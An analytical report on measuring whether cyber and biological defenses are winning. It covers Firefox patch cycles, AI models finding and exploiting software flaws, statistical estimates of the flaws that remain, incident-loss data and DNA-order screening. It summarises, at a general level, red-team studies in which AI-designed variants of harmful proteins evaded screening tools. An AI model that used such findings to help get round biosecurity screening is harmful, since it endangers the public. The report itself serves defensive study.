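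Mozilla has halved Firefox's release cycle and now ships updates every week. Until a patch is out, it also keeps secret the tests that check whether the bug has returned, since these can reveal how the bug worked. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that Mozilla restricts access to its reports on fixed security bugs until most users have updated. These measures help, but an attacker can still read the changed code. If a fix enters the public code at a random point in the week and ships with the next weekly update, it is visible for an average of three and a half days before release, and GLM 5.3 needed no more than two days.

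Mozilla next plans to publish fixes for bugs in the page-displaying code at different times from fixes for bugs that let an attacker escape the sealed-off process. An attacker could then learn only half of an attack from recent patches and would have to find the other half alone. Mozilla hasn't said when this will start. The plan would make attacks like Epoch AI's harder but wouldn't rule them out, since GLM 5.3 combined a published fix with an unpublished flaw. It also depends on users updating promptly, since someone who is a month behind will still be missing both kinds of fix after Mozilla has published them.

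## Estimates of how many flaws remain

Repair times show how quickly defenders fix known flaws. Whether they ever finish depends on how many flaws remain, meaning vulnerabilities that defenders have not yet found. This number bears more directly on lasting security than any other. If a program has a few hundred flaws and defenders can find nearly all of them, repairs could end a class of attack, and next year's stronger attacker would have almost nothing to exploit. If it has tens of thousands, each repair barely reduces the attacker's options.

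Defenders may not need to find every flaw. An attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code Firefox uses to display pages with a second flaw that lets the attack escape the sealed-off process where that code runs. With 100 flaws of the first kind and 20 of the second, there are 2,000 possible pairs. Repairing 90 percent of each kind leaves 20 pairs, and repairing every flaw of one kind leaves none.

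### Mozilla's argument

Any program of finite length has a finite number of defects, so Mozilla's statement in April 2026 that "the defects are finite" is useful only if the number is small enough to work through. Mozilla thinks it is, because programmers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. Its flaws should therefore be of kinds that people can understand.

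Automated tools used to miss many of those flaws. The main technique, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes, but it reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview reads code as well as the best human researchers, and that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can detect and the model can't. Before that, according to Mozilla, nobody in the industry thought eliminating exploits was realistic, and the goal was to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

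The last step of the argument has a gap, because a model that can find every kind of flaw won't necessarily find every flaw, just as a proofreader who knows every spelling rule still misses typos. Comparing the model with the best people shows that it is as good as they are, but not how many flaws both miss.

Mozilla's caveat is that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand. This applies more to future code than to old code, so Mozilla could be right about Firefox in 2026 but wrong about it in 2030.

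### Earlier attempts to measure depletion

People argued about whether searching uses up a program's flaws long before AI could do the searching. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs of depletion in four operating systems. The method is to count the flaws that people find each quarter in one fixed release. If they are using up the supply, the count should fall along a curve:

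flaws found per quarter = A × e^(−t/θ)

Here A is the starting rate, t is the release's age in quarters, and θ sets how slowly the rate falls. The area under the curve is the original number of flaws, N = A × θ. If searchers initially find 20 flaws a quarter and θ is 10, the program began with 200 flaws, and searchers will find half of them in about seven quarters. If the rate never falls, the curve gives no finite total.

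Rescorla found no statistically significant fall in any of the four systems. The best-fitting curve for Sun's Solaris implied that finding half of its flaws would take more than eight years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. The Windows NT 4.0 data were so irregular that curve fitting failed. These results are weak evidence against depletion because two of the systems had only 39 and 51 recorded flaws, too few to reveal a slow decline.

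Rescorla also questioned whether people who find flaws should report them, since a published repair helps attackers too. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. If p is the chance of that, reporting reduces the total damage only when

p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Private harm is the damage while only a few attackers know of the flaw, and public harm is the damage after publication. If private harm is a quarter of public harm, p has to be above 80 percent. In a program with a nearly endless supply of flaws, p would be far lower. The argument is weaker when both sides search with similar AI models, because they then tend to find the same flaws.

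Ozment challenged Rescorla on both points in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Records for Microsoft products showed that separate people often found the same flaw within a fairly short time. Ozment also pointed out that the curve is valid only if the code stays the same apart from repairs and if time is measured in a way that reflects how hard people are searching. Rescorla's database had unreliable dates and no information on search effort.

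Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) found better evidence of depletion. It traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present in May 1998, when the study period began. People found 51 of those old flaws in the first three years and 21 in the last three. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and the median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years. Later versions introduced the other 53 flaws, so the developers were adding new flaws while they removed old ones.

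Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure the searchers' effort or skill either, and skill turned out to matter. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD in 2026. The bug was therefore in the code for most or all of the study period and went unrepaired for another two decades. One bug doesn't overturn the result, but a curve based on reported flaws covers only flaws that searchers could find at the time.

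The same limit applies to Firefox. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both programs, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer code. Their Firefox total averages about 180 flaws a year. The 271 flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox equal about a year and a half of discoveries at that rate, despite the researchers' conclusion that the number remaining was falling.

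Discovery rates also depend on how many people are looking. Using a decade of data, *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that factors outside the software affected the rate much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of people making them. A drop in discoveries may mean only that people have moved on to another program.

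RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined the question from the attacker's side, using data on more than 200 exploits from a private stockpile. It estimated that an exploit and its underlying flaw survived for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile. At that rate, roughly three-quarters would still be secret after five years. Both figures date from when people did nearly all of the searching for flaws, and rediscovery is probably much more common now.

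### Estimating from overlap

How often two searchers find the same flaw is also a clue to how many flaws exist. If they search the same version of a program separately and find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few left. If they find almost entirely different ones, there are probably many. The usual estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers that each searcher finds and m is the number that both find. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

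If one searcher finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 of these are the same, the second has found 40 percent of the first one's flaws. Its 80 flaws are probably about 40 percent of all the flaws too, which puts the total at about 200. Together the searchers have found 140, so about 60 remain. With only four flaws in common, the estimated total would be 2,000 but very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 800 to 7,300.

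The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so a mixture of easy and hard flaws can make the estimate far too low. In a program with 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, suppose two searchers each find 80 percent of the easy flaws and 2 percent of the hard ones, for 98 flaws apiece, with about 64 found by both. The formula puts the total at 149. The searchers have found 132 different flaws between them, so about 17 seem to remain, but the true number is 868.

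That error makes a program look nearly clean when it isn't. Two runs of the same AI model are especially prone to it. The opposite error occurs if the searchers divide the code between them, because they will then have few finds in common even if few flaws exist.

Published results from OpenAI's Linux run nearly provide an overlap. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were under public discussion. If other people had found that third independently, they had probably found about a third of all the flaws the model could find, and N would be three times the number they found. But the published figures don't include that number. Some of the discussion may also have been about OpenAI's own reports, since *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (InternetUA, 2026) says that the company gave Linux developers 304 findings.

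### The Firefox series

Defenders usually repair what they find before they search again, so the second search can't turn up the same flaws. Another formula uses the fall in the number of finds instead. If each search finds a share p of the flaws present, the first finds n1 = pN and the second finds n2 = p(N − n1). Solving for N gives

N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

Firefox is the obvious program to try this on because several AI models have searched it in turn. The latest is GPT-6 Cyber, the OpenAI model used in the October Linux run. It found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) gives the severity ratings for Firefox 159.

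| Source of the count | Flaws | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (fixed in Firefox 148) | 22 | Security-sensitive bugs |
| Mythos Preview (fixed in Firefox 150, April) | 271 | Vulnerabilities, with no breakdown by severity |
| GPT-6 Cyber (announced in November) | 81 | New high-severity flaws only |
| All searchers (fixed in Firefox 159, October) | 167 | 108 high, 52 moderate and 7 low severity |

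With 271 flaws found in the first search and 81 in the second, the formula gives a total of 271² / (271 − 81), or about 387. By that estimate, Mythos Preview found 70 percent of them, about 35 remained after both searches, and one more search would find most of those.

Mozilla has already fixed more flaws than the supposed total. It fixed 271 in Firefox 150 and 167 in Firefox 159, which adds up to 438, not counting its fixes in the eight versions between them.

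The 81 flaws can't simply be added to that sum, because Firefox 159 probably fixed some of them. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the security notes for that version. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with finding all 167 flaws fixed in that version, about twice the 81 that OpenAI announced. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), from two weeks before Firefox 159, already credits an OpenAI researcher with at least six high-impact bugs, which may be among the 81.

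The exact overlap is unknown. The total is 438 if all 81 are among the 167 and 519 if none are, and the estimate fails in either case.

### Why the estimate fails

The formula assumes equally thorough searches, which these were not. Applied to the first two rounds, it gives 22² / (22 − 271), an impossible estimate of about minus two flaws, because the second model found far more than the first. The estimate of 387 looks reasonable but rests on the same assumption. If Firefox had 2,000 flaws in April, Mythos Preview found 14 percent of them and GPT-6 Cyber found 5 percent of the rest, which could easily happen if OpenAI ran a smaller search. The fall from 271 to 81 is what we would expect if Mozilla's argument is right, but without figures for the effort behind each search it is only weak evidence of depletion.

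The two counts also differ in severity, since the 81 flaws are all high-severity and the 271 may include minor ones. If 180 of the 271 were high-severity, the formula would give a total of 327 high-severity flaws. If 100 were, it would give 526, and if 81 or fewer were, it would give no usable answer.

Firefox's code changed between the searches as well. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) notes that Mozilla now releases a new version every two weeks, and new code can bring new flaws. If programmers add a flaws between searches and each search finds a share p of those present, the number left after each search settles at

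a × (1 − p) / p

With 50 new flaws per round and searches that find 70 percent, about 21 flaws always remain. If the searches find 99 percent, the average falls to about half a flaw. So even if Mozilla eventually clears out the old flaws, to stay secure it would still have to catch nearly all of the new ones, preferably before release.

Changes in counting rules can make the numbers jump too. Mozilla used to publish a single CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, for all the memory-safety flaws that its own staff found and that were fixed in a release. It now publishes one for each bug. A reader of Schneier's blog found only three bugs credited to Claude in the notes for Firefox 150, although Mozilla had announced 271. Grouping probably explains much of that gap. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies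 don't have to publish entries for flaws they find themselves.

### When the searcher runs out before the flaws do

OpenAI's two Linux runs are easier to compare, because both models used the same research harness. GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws in July, and GPT-6 Cyber produced them for 948 in October. OpenAI concluded that stronger models find more vulnerabilities.

Suppose defenders had kept using only the July model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They repair the first 166 flaws, search again and find 40, then repair those and find ten more. The formula estimates a total of 219 flaws, and the third search matches its prediction almost exactly. Having found 216, the defenders announce that about three are left. In October, the stronger model finds hundreds more. The defenders had been finding fewer flaws because they were running out of ones that GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit, but the kernel still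 had many others. A falling discovery rate may therefore mean that the searcher is reaching its limit, even when many flaws remain.

Some of the increase from 166 to 948 may reflect better exploitation rather than better searching. GPT-6 Cyber also confirmed 776 flaws that it couldn't use to take control of a machine, but a later model might be able to use some of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) mentions at least ten previously unknown attack techniques. In Firefox, the model showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. The number of dangerous flaws can therefore rise even if nobody writes new code, and defenders who repair only the flaws with working exploits are relying on attackers not becoming more skilled.

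### How to test for depletion

In a convincing test, defenders would use one model to search a frozen version of a program repeatedly, with the same budget each time, and repair every flaw they found until the searches turned up almost nothing. A stronger model would then search the repaired version on the same budget. If it found 300 more flaws, the earlier decline reflected the first model's limits rather than a shortage of flaws. If it found five, and an even stronger model later found none, the flaws would probably be running out. Each new model would stand in for a better-equipped future attacker, because a claim of lasting security has to cover such attackers.

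Firefox could provide a useful result much sooner. Its old source code is public, so OpenAI could run GPT-6 Cyber on the last version before Mozilla repaired Mythos Preview's 271 flaws and count how many of them it found. If it found 400 flaws in all, including 250 of the 271, the overlap formula would put the total at about 434. If only 90 of its 400 were among the 271, the estimate would be about 1,200. The model must not have seen the published repairs, either in training or during the test, or the overlap would be too high. Even then, the estimate would be closer to a minimum than a best guess, because both models may miss the same hard flaws.

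Planting flaws is another way to measure how much a search misses. If a model finds 95 of 100 planted flaws along with 190 real ones, the program probably had about 200 real flaws, so about ten remain. But it is difficult to make the planted flaws as hard to find as the real ones. People can plant only flaws they can think of, and the real flaws that survive years of searching may be ones nobody has thought of.

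New code needs its own figures. Mozilla could record when each flaw entered the program, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, and publish the share of new flaws that it catches before release. It would have to count individual bugs under fixed severity rules and state how much computing power each search used. If stronger models kept finding almost nothing in the old code, and almost no new flaws reached users, Mozilla would have good evidence that Firefox's flaws were running out. Less well-funded projects would still have to find people to write the repairs, and the Project Glasswing backlog shows that this is a serious obstacle.

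## Losses, incidents and combined indicators

Software flaws matter because attackers use them to harm people. If defenders write software with fewer flaws and catch intruders sooner, but attacks do as much damage as before, people are no safer. Doctors likewise judge a cholesterol drug by whether patients have fewer heart attacks.

By that standard, defenders of computer systems have done badly. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records to track security incidents and their costs, in 2024 dollars.

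| | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents per quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 |
| Typical organization's chance of an incident within a year | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Median loss per incident | $190,000 | $2.9 million |
| Loss at the 90th percentile | $6.0 million | $28.5 million |
| Median loss as a share of revenue | 0.08% | 0.65% |

Incidents per quarter rose about 6.5-fold and the median loss about 15-fold. The estimated yearly chance of an incident overstates the risk for organizations in general, because the calculation includes only those that have had a publicly known incident at some point.

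The fifteenfold rise is also less certain than it looks. It comes from a modeled trend that ends at $2.9 million, while the median loss recorded for 2024 is $950,000. Using that median, the rise would be fivefold, or about 11 percent a year instead of 19. Insurance claims fit the lower figure better, though they cover a shorter period. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 US claims and found that the median impact rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, or about 8 percent a year after inflation.

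Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, accounts for much of the increase. The median ransomware loss rose twentyfold, to $3.2 million, while the median for other system intrusions doubled. The 90th-percentile loss from those other intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million.

### What else moves the loss figures

Harm can rise while defenses improve because there are more computers to attack. Suppose attackers break into 1 percent of a million machines one year, and 0.3 percent of ten million machines some years later. Break-ins have tripled, from 10,000 to 30,000, although each machine is less than a third as likely to be broken into. Harm per machine is therefore a better guide than total harm to whether defense has improved, though total harm still shows whether society is better off.

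Disclosure laws have also brought more incidents into the public record. That inflates the count but should lower the median loss, because many of the added cases are minor, such as files left open by accident. The median rose anyway, so better reporting can't explain both trends. The median also depends on the source. Among 2024 events that the news-tracking service Feedly picked up, it was $28.5 million, 30 times the figure from public records for the same year, because journalists mostly cover large losses.

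Insurance data can also mislead. Verizon leaves out claims on which the insurer paid nothing because the loss was below the deductible, the part that the customer pays. Suppose five firms lose $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $100,000 and $300,000. With a $10,000 deductible, all five claims count and the median is $60,000. If insurers raise the deductible to $50,000, the two smallest losses drop out and the median rises to $100,000, although no firm lost more. The number of claims is also hard to interpret. Security Magazine reports that US cyber insurance premiums fell to $9.14 billion while claims rose by 40 percent. Claims could have risen because there were more attacks or because policies became cheaper and more firms bought them.

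A government's efforts to improve security can raise the cost of a breach. The average US breach cost a record amount in 2025, which IBM attributed partly to higher regulatory fines, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

A fall in harm is just as ambiguous, since attackers may have chosen to hold back. In *How do we know when cyber defenses are working?* (Brookings), Josephine Wolff considers why Russian cyberattacks did less damage than expected after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Microsoft counted 22 successful destructive attacks in the first week of the war and fewer than ten in each later week through April. The drop could reflect strong defense or half-hearted offense, but Russian attempts appeared to be increasing at the same time, which makes strong defense more likely. Wolff suggests studying near misses, including how far intruders got before defenders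 stopped them.

The hardest problem is that a few catastrophes dominate the totals. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covered 103 extreme events, and one of them, Russia's release of the NotPetya malware in 2017, caused $3.5 billion in losses, nearly 20 percent of the total. Such events raise the average loss far more than the median, which is why the median reported loss over the past decade was about $600,000 while the average was $14 million. Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because ten years without a catastrophe are still compatible with a 26 percent chance of one in any given year, by the same arithmetic as for a red team that never gets in.

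Smaller samples vary even more. At the insurer Resilience, breaches at vendors caused 34 percent of losses in the first half of 2025 and 2.3 percent a year later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This drop does not show that vendors became fifteen times safer.

### The Columbia framework

Because no single figure is reliable, a team at Columbia University has tried to judge the balance between attackers and defenders from many figures at once. *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024) places cyberspace on a scale from defender supremacy to attacker supremacy. "Winning" means moving toward the defenders' end, so defenders can be winning while attackers still have the advantage.

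The team sorts indicators into threat (what attackers have to do), vulnerability (how weak the targets are) and consequence (how much harm results). For each indicator, it states in advance what should happen if defenders are gaining. These are some of the main indicators, with the results Healey and Jain published in July 2025.

| Group | If defenders are gaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers turn from stolen passwords to harder methods | Yes, since 2021 |
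| Threat | Defenders detect intruders sooner | From more than 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Threat | Criminal groups earn less and struggle to recruit | Mostly anecdotes |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer severe flaws | Scanned applications with none of ten major kinds of flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% |
| Vulnerability | No single kind of flaw dominates | Google halved memory-safety flaws in Android |
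| Consequence | Incidents become rarer | 6.5 times as many per quarter since 2008 |
| Consequence | Each incident costs less | Median loss up about fifteenfold |
| Consequence | Catastrophes become rarer | Insurance payouts for them are falling |
| Consequence | Fewer people die | No solid data |

Another consequence indicator is the number of victims per incident, which should fall toward one. North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures hit one company, while NotPetya spread to many.

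Many of these indicators mean little on their own. For example, a rise in zero-day attacks is a good sign only if attackers are also abandoning old flaws and losing their footholds sooner. Exploit prices and time-to-exploit also need support from other evidence.

The team's main rule is to compare trends across independent datasets instead of relying on any one figure. Detection times fell across these datasets, though by different amounts. Mandiant, Verizon and the security company SecureWorks all found a steep fall, which remained in Mandiant's data after the researchers allowed for ransomware. IBM found a much smaller one.

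In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, Healey (2024) defended this approach by comparing it to monetary policy. A central banker who sees inflation climb from 6 percent to well over 7 knows what to do without the exact number. Healey also wants officials to predict how the trend will change before they act. Supporters of "defending forward", the US military's policy of disrupting hostile hackers abroad, never specified whether attacks should drop steeply or grow more slowly, so it is hard to tell whether the policy worked.

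Such curves can show that defenders are gaining but not that they are ahead. Healey also acknowledges that the curves show only correlation. For example, ransomware revenue fell by 35 percent in 2024, but police action and victims' refusal to pay may have mattered more than better software.

### Large firms and small ones

Technical scores have improved while harm has risen, but the trend in harm differs by firm size. Since 2008, the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with under $100 million in revenue. For firms with more than $100 billion, it has fallen by a third, or by half according to the Cyentia Institute's list of key findings. These largest firms are still nearly six times as likely to have an incident as firms with under $10 million in revenue.

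Small firms also have less capacity to absorb a loss. In Verizon's insurance data, the costliest 2.5 percent of claims from firms with under $25 million in revenue exceeded 7 percent of annual revenue. For larger firms, the equivalent figure was no more than 2 percent.

### The picture in 2026

Columbia planned an annual report but has apparently not published a later edition. Newer data from some of the same sources give a partial update. Kutscher reports Mandiant's figures for 2025, and Verizon covers breaches up to November 2025. The cost figure is from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*.

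| Indicator | Previous | Latest | Better for defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to detect intruders (Mandiant) | 11 days | 14 days | No |
| Intrusions that victims detected themselves (Mandiant) | 43% | 52% | Yes |
| Flaws under attack that organizations fully patched (Verizon) | 38% | 26% | No |
| Share of breaches involving ransomware (Verizon) | 44% | 48% | No |
| Median ransom paid (Verizon) | $150,000 | $139,875 | Yes |
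| Average cost of a breach (IBM) | about $4.5 million | $4.99 million | No |

The slower detection may be real. IBM's average time to identify and contain a breach also rose, by six days to 247, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, though a 2.5 percent change is weak confirmation. Kutscher thinks attackers have become better at evading defenses. A different mix of cases could also raise the median, because espionage cases and cases of North Koreans working undercover in companies' IT departments each took a median of 122 days to detect. Either way, an increase of three days reverses very little of the fall from more than 400 days.

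Verizon found that exploits started 31 percent of breaches and stolen passwords only 13 percent. Under Healey and Jain's framework, this would be good news, because attackers who can't log in have to do the harder work of breaking in. That reading was probably still fair in 2025, when Mandiant attributed most successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures. But a high share of exploits may soon stop being a good sign, because attackers may choose exploits for their ease once AI can build them for a few dollars.

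### The Red Queen and other explanations

Healey and Jain explain the conflict by what biologists call the Red Queen effect. Better defenses drive out the weakest attackers, but the survivors are more agile and dangerous, so defenders have to keep improving just to keep up. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, praised the project and repeated its description of the survivors as "fewer but fiercer predators".

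The idea that attackers have become fewer but more capable fits ransomware, where the typical loss has grown enormously, but it fits the rest of the data less well. Such attackers should cause fewer incidents and target the richest victims, but incidents have multiplied, and the risk has shifted from the largest firms toward small ones. If attackers and defenders were improving at the same rate, harm should have stayed level, but it has risen.

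The Cyentia Institute suggests some alternative explanations, but stresses that it can't identify the cause from its data. Criminals may have turned to attacking many easy targets, and small firms may have put more of their business online than they could protect. On this view, the defenses work, but too few organizations have them.

The technical scores may even describe different firms from the ones that suffer the harm. The software results come largely from companies that scan or test their customers' products, and firms that pay for this probably take security more seriously than most. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident falls from 30 to 20 percent at ten large firms and rises from 2 to 5 percent at 1,000 small ones. The expected number of incidents rises from 23 to 52 a year, but a testing company whose customers are all large firms would accurately report that their risk had fallen.

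This seems to explain the split by firm size better than the Red Queen does, though both could be true. Researchers could test the two explanations by matching firms' scan results to their later losses. If firms with improving scores suffer less harm than similar firms whose scores aren't improving, the main problem is that too few firms are well defended. If harm rises just as fast at both kinds of firm, fiercer attackers are the more likely explanation. Counting active criminal groups would also help, since weaker groups should be disappearing if the Red Queen account is right.

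The indicators may also conflict partly because more secure new software can't reduce harm until people stop running the old software. Healey and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which 91 percent of the codebases examined had components that were more than four years out of date or had seen no development for two years.

### When agreement is evidence

Combining indicators helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three indicators points in the right direction 70 percent of the time, and before seeing them an observer thinks defenders are as likely to be gaining as losing. If all three show a gain and their errors are independent, the probability that defenders are gaining rises to about 93 percent. If all three come from the same data and always err together, the probability rises only to 70 percent, the same as with one indicator.

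The strongest evidence of rising harm is Healey and Jain's list of increases in incidents, each firm's risk, the median loss and losses relative to revenue. All four measures come from the Cyentia Institute's study and largely from one commercial database, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Verizon's insurance claims provide a more independent check on the size of losses, but not on the number of attacks.

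Separate datasets can also share a bias. Mandiant, Verizon and SecureWorks can measure detection times only for intrusions that someone eventually detected. If the stealthiest attackers became impossible to find, all three averages could improve. Loss and incident data also describe past attackers, not future ones with better tools.

A single index would make these problems harder to see. For example, a 20 percent improvement in threat indicators and a 30 percent improvement in vulnerability indicators could offset a 50 percent worsening in consequence.

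| Weight on threat / vulnerability / consequence | Change in index |
|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | +10% |
| One-third each | 0 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | −12.5% |

With equal weights, the index shows no change, even though defenses improved and harm rose sharply. With other weights, it can favor either offense or defense. A consumer price index takes its weights from household spending, but there is no comparable basis for deciding how many days of faster detection are worth one more bankrupt firm. Healey and colleagues propose a price index for a fixed basket of similar zero-days, which is more reasonable because everything in it has a price in dollars. For the balance as a whole, they score threat, vulnerability and consequence separately, so an official can see that the first two have improved and ask why the third has not.

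## Measures of defense against biological attack

Progress in computer security can be judged from thousands of recorded incidents a year, but deliberate releases of disease are too rare for that, and a long quiet period may mean only that few people have tried. Judging whether biology is becoming defense-dominant therefore requires measuring each defense separately: how often DNA companies catch dangerous orders, how soon doctors notice an outbreak, how long a vaccine takes, and how much infection clean air and masks prevent.

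| Software measure | Counterpart in biology |
|---|---|
| Attacker's cost relative to defender's | Rough estimates only |
| Exploit prices | None, because there is no lawful market |
| Red-team success rate | Tests of DNA-order screening, but not of a whole attack |
| Time-to-exploit | None, because there are too few attacks to average |
| Time-to-patch (repair written) | Time from identifying a pathogen to an approved vaccine |
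| Time-to-patch (repair installed) | Time until most people have had the vaccine |
| Remaining flaws | No usable count |
| Losses | Natural epidemics, as a stand-in |

Red teams can test whether screening catches a dangerous sequence, but they can't release a disease as a test. Even studying whether AI helps people make a weapon could breach the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Researchers therefore measure performance on harmless stand-in tasks. Governments also classify much of the relevant data.

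Biological defense differs from software defense most in repair. Mozilla can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every Firefox user, but health workers have to reach each person with a vaccine, some people refuse it, and protection often fades. Defenders also have no real equivalent to Mozilla's hope of finding every flaw, because the list of biological threats is much harder to complete. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, puts the number of known human pathogens above 1,500, not counting engineered variants.

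### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a careful company checks who the customer is and runs software that looks for dangerous sequences. Researchers measure how well the software works by running test sequences through it. They use test sequences because nobody knows what share of real dangerous orders companies catch, since the ones that get through look like any others.

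In the best-known test, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), a Microsoft-led team including Wittmann and Alexanian used freely available AI software to design variants of harmful proteins, then checked whether screening tools flagged them. The tools didn't flag them reliably, but detection improved greatly after software updates. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports an average detection rate of 97 percent across the updated tools.

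That figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work. An average can also hide a weak tool. If three tools catch 99 percent and a fourth catches 91, the average is 97, but the fourth tool misses dangerous orders at three times the average rate.

Software can also achieve a high detection rate by flagging too many orders. Suppose one order in a million is dangerous, and the software flags 97 percent of dangerous orders and 1 percent of harmless ones. A million orders then produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one, and a tired employee may approve the dangerous order along with the harmless ones. False alarms are common in practice. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test in which an average of 34 percent of a standard search tool's results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin.

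In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated tools a harder test, with 5,505 dangerous designs and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous designs and a fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. But the test included only designs that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study, so it gives little information about the kinds the tools had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA, which gave the team access to the tools but also an interest in the result.

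The paper expects this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design tools improve, and calls for software that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known threats. No such software is ready for use. The paper treats a laboratory study with harmless proteins as somewhat reassuring for now, because the results suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape updated screening. This is evidence that defenders are ahead, but the paper expresses doubt that they will stay ahead.

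Screening software only helps if companies use it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set two targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit: more than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should pass realistic red-team tests. If both targets were met and the 90 percent referred only to companies that screen, about 72 percent of all companies would stop a dangerous order.

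The protection from a 72 percent refusal rate depends on what happens after a refusal. If a refused buyer can try elsewhere, the chance of at least one success in three attempts at randomly chosen companies is 63 percent. If every flagged order leads to a police investigation, the buyer has a 72 percent chance of being stopped after the first attempt. This is a good reason to measure how many flagged orders companies report, as well as how many they flag. The share of companies that refuse is also a poor guide to the share of orders refused, since a few large companies may fill most orders.

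The United States adopted a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the national standards agency, NIST, will red-team screening software and suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for their own screening. Screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but binds only buyers who receive federal research money. A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening, and NIST's results could look excellent while the least careful suppliers remain untested.

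### Time to detection

If a dangerous pathogen does get out, the next measure is how long after the first infection someone detects it. The virus that causes Covid-19 probably began infecting people in October or November 2019, and doctors in Wuhan recognized a new disease in late December, so detection took one to three months. The range is wide because scientists have to estimate the date of the first infection afterward. As with computer intrusions, average detection times leave out outbreaks that nobody noticed.

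Because cases grow exponentially, making monitoring much more sensitive brings detection forward only modestly. Suppose cases double every four days in a city of a million people, starting from one. A system that detects an outbreak once one person in 1,000 is infected raises the alarm at 1,000 cases, after about 40 days. A system a hundred times as sensitive raises it at ten cases, after about 13 days. The alarm comes less than four weeks earlier, but that could be decisive, because health workers have a fair chance of tracing and isolating ten people and very little chance with 1,000.

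*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring and diagnoses its failures. But one pandemic is a small sample, and a deliberate attack could be harder to spot because an attacker might release a pathogen in several cities at once or choose one that spreads before people feel ill.

### Time to a vaccine

Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, far faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease. Giving half of the world's people a first dose took most of another year. These two intervals correspond to developing a fix and deploying it, and they were about equally long.

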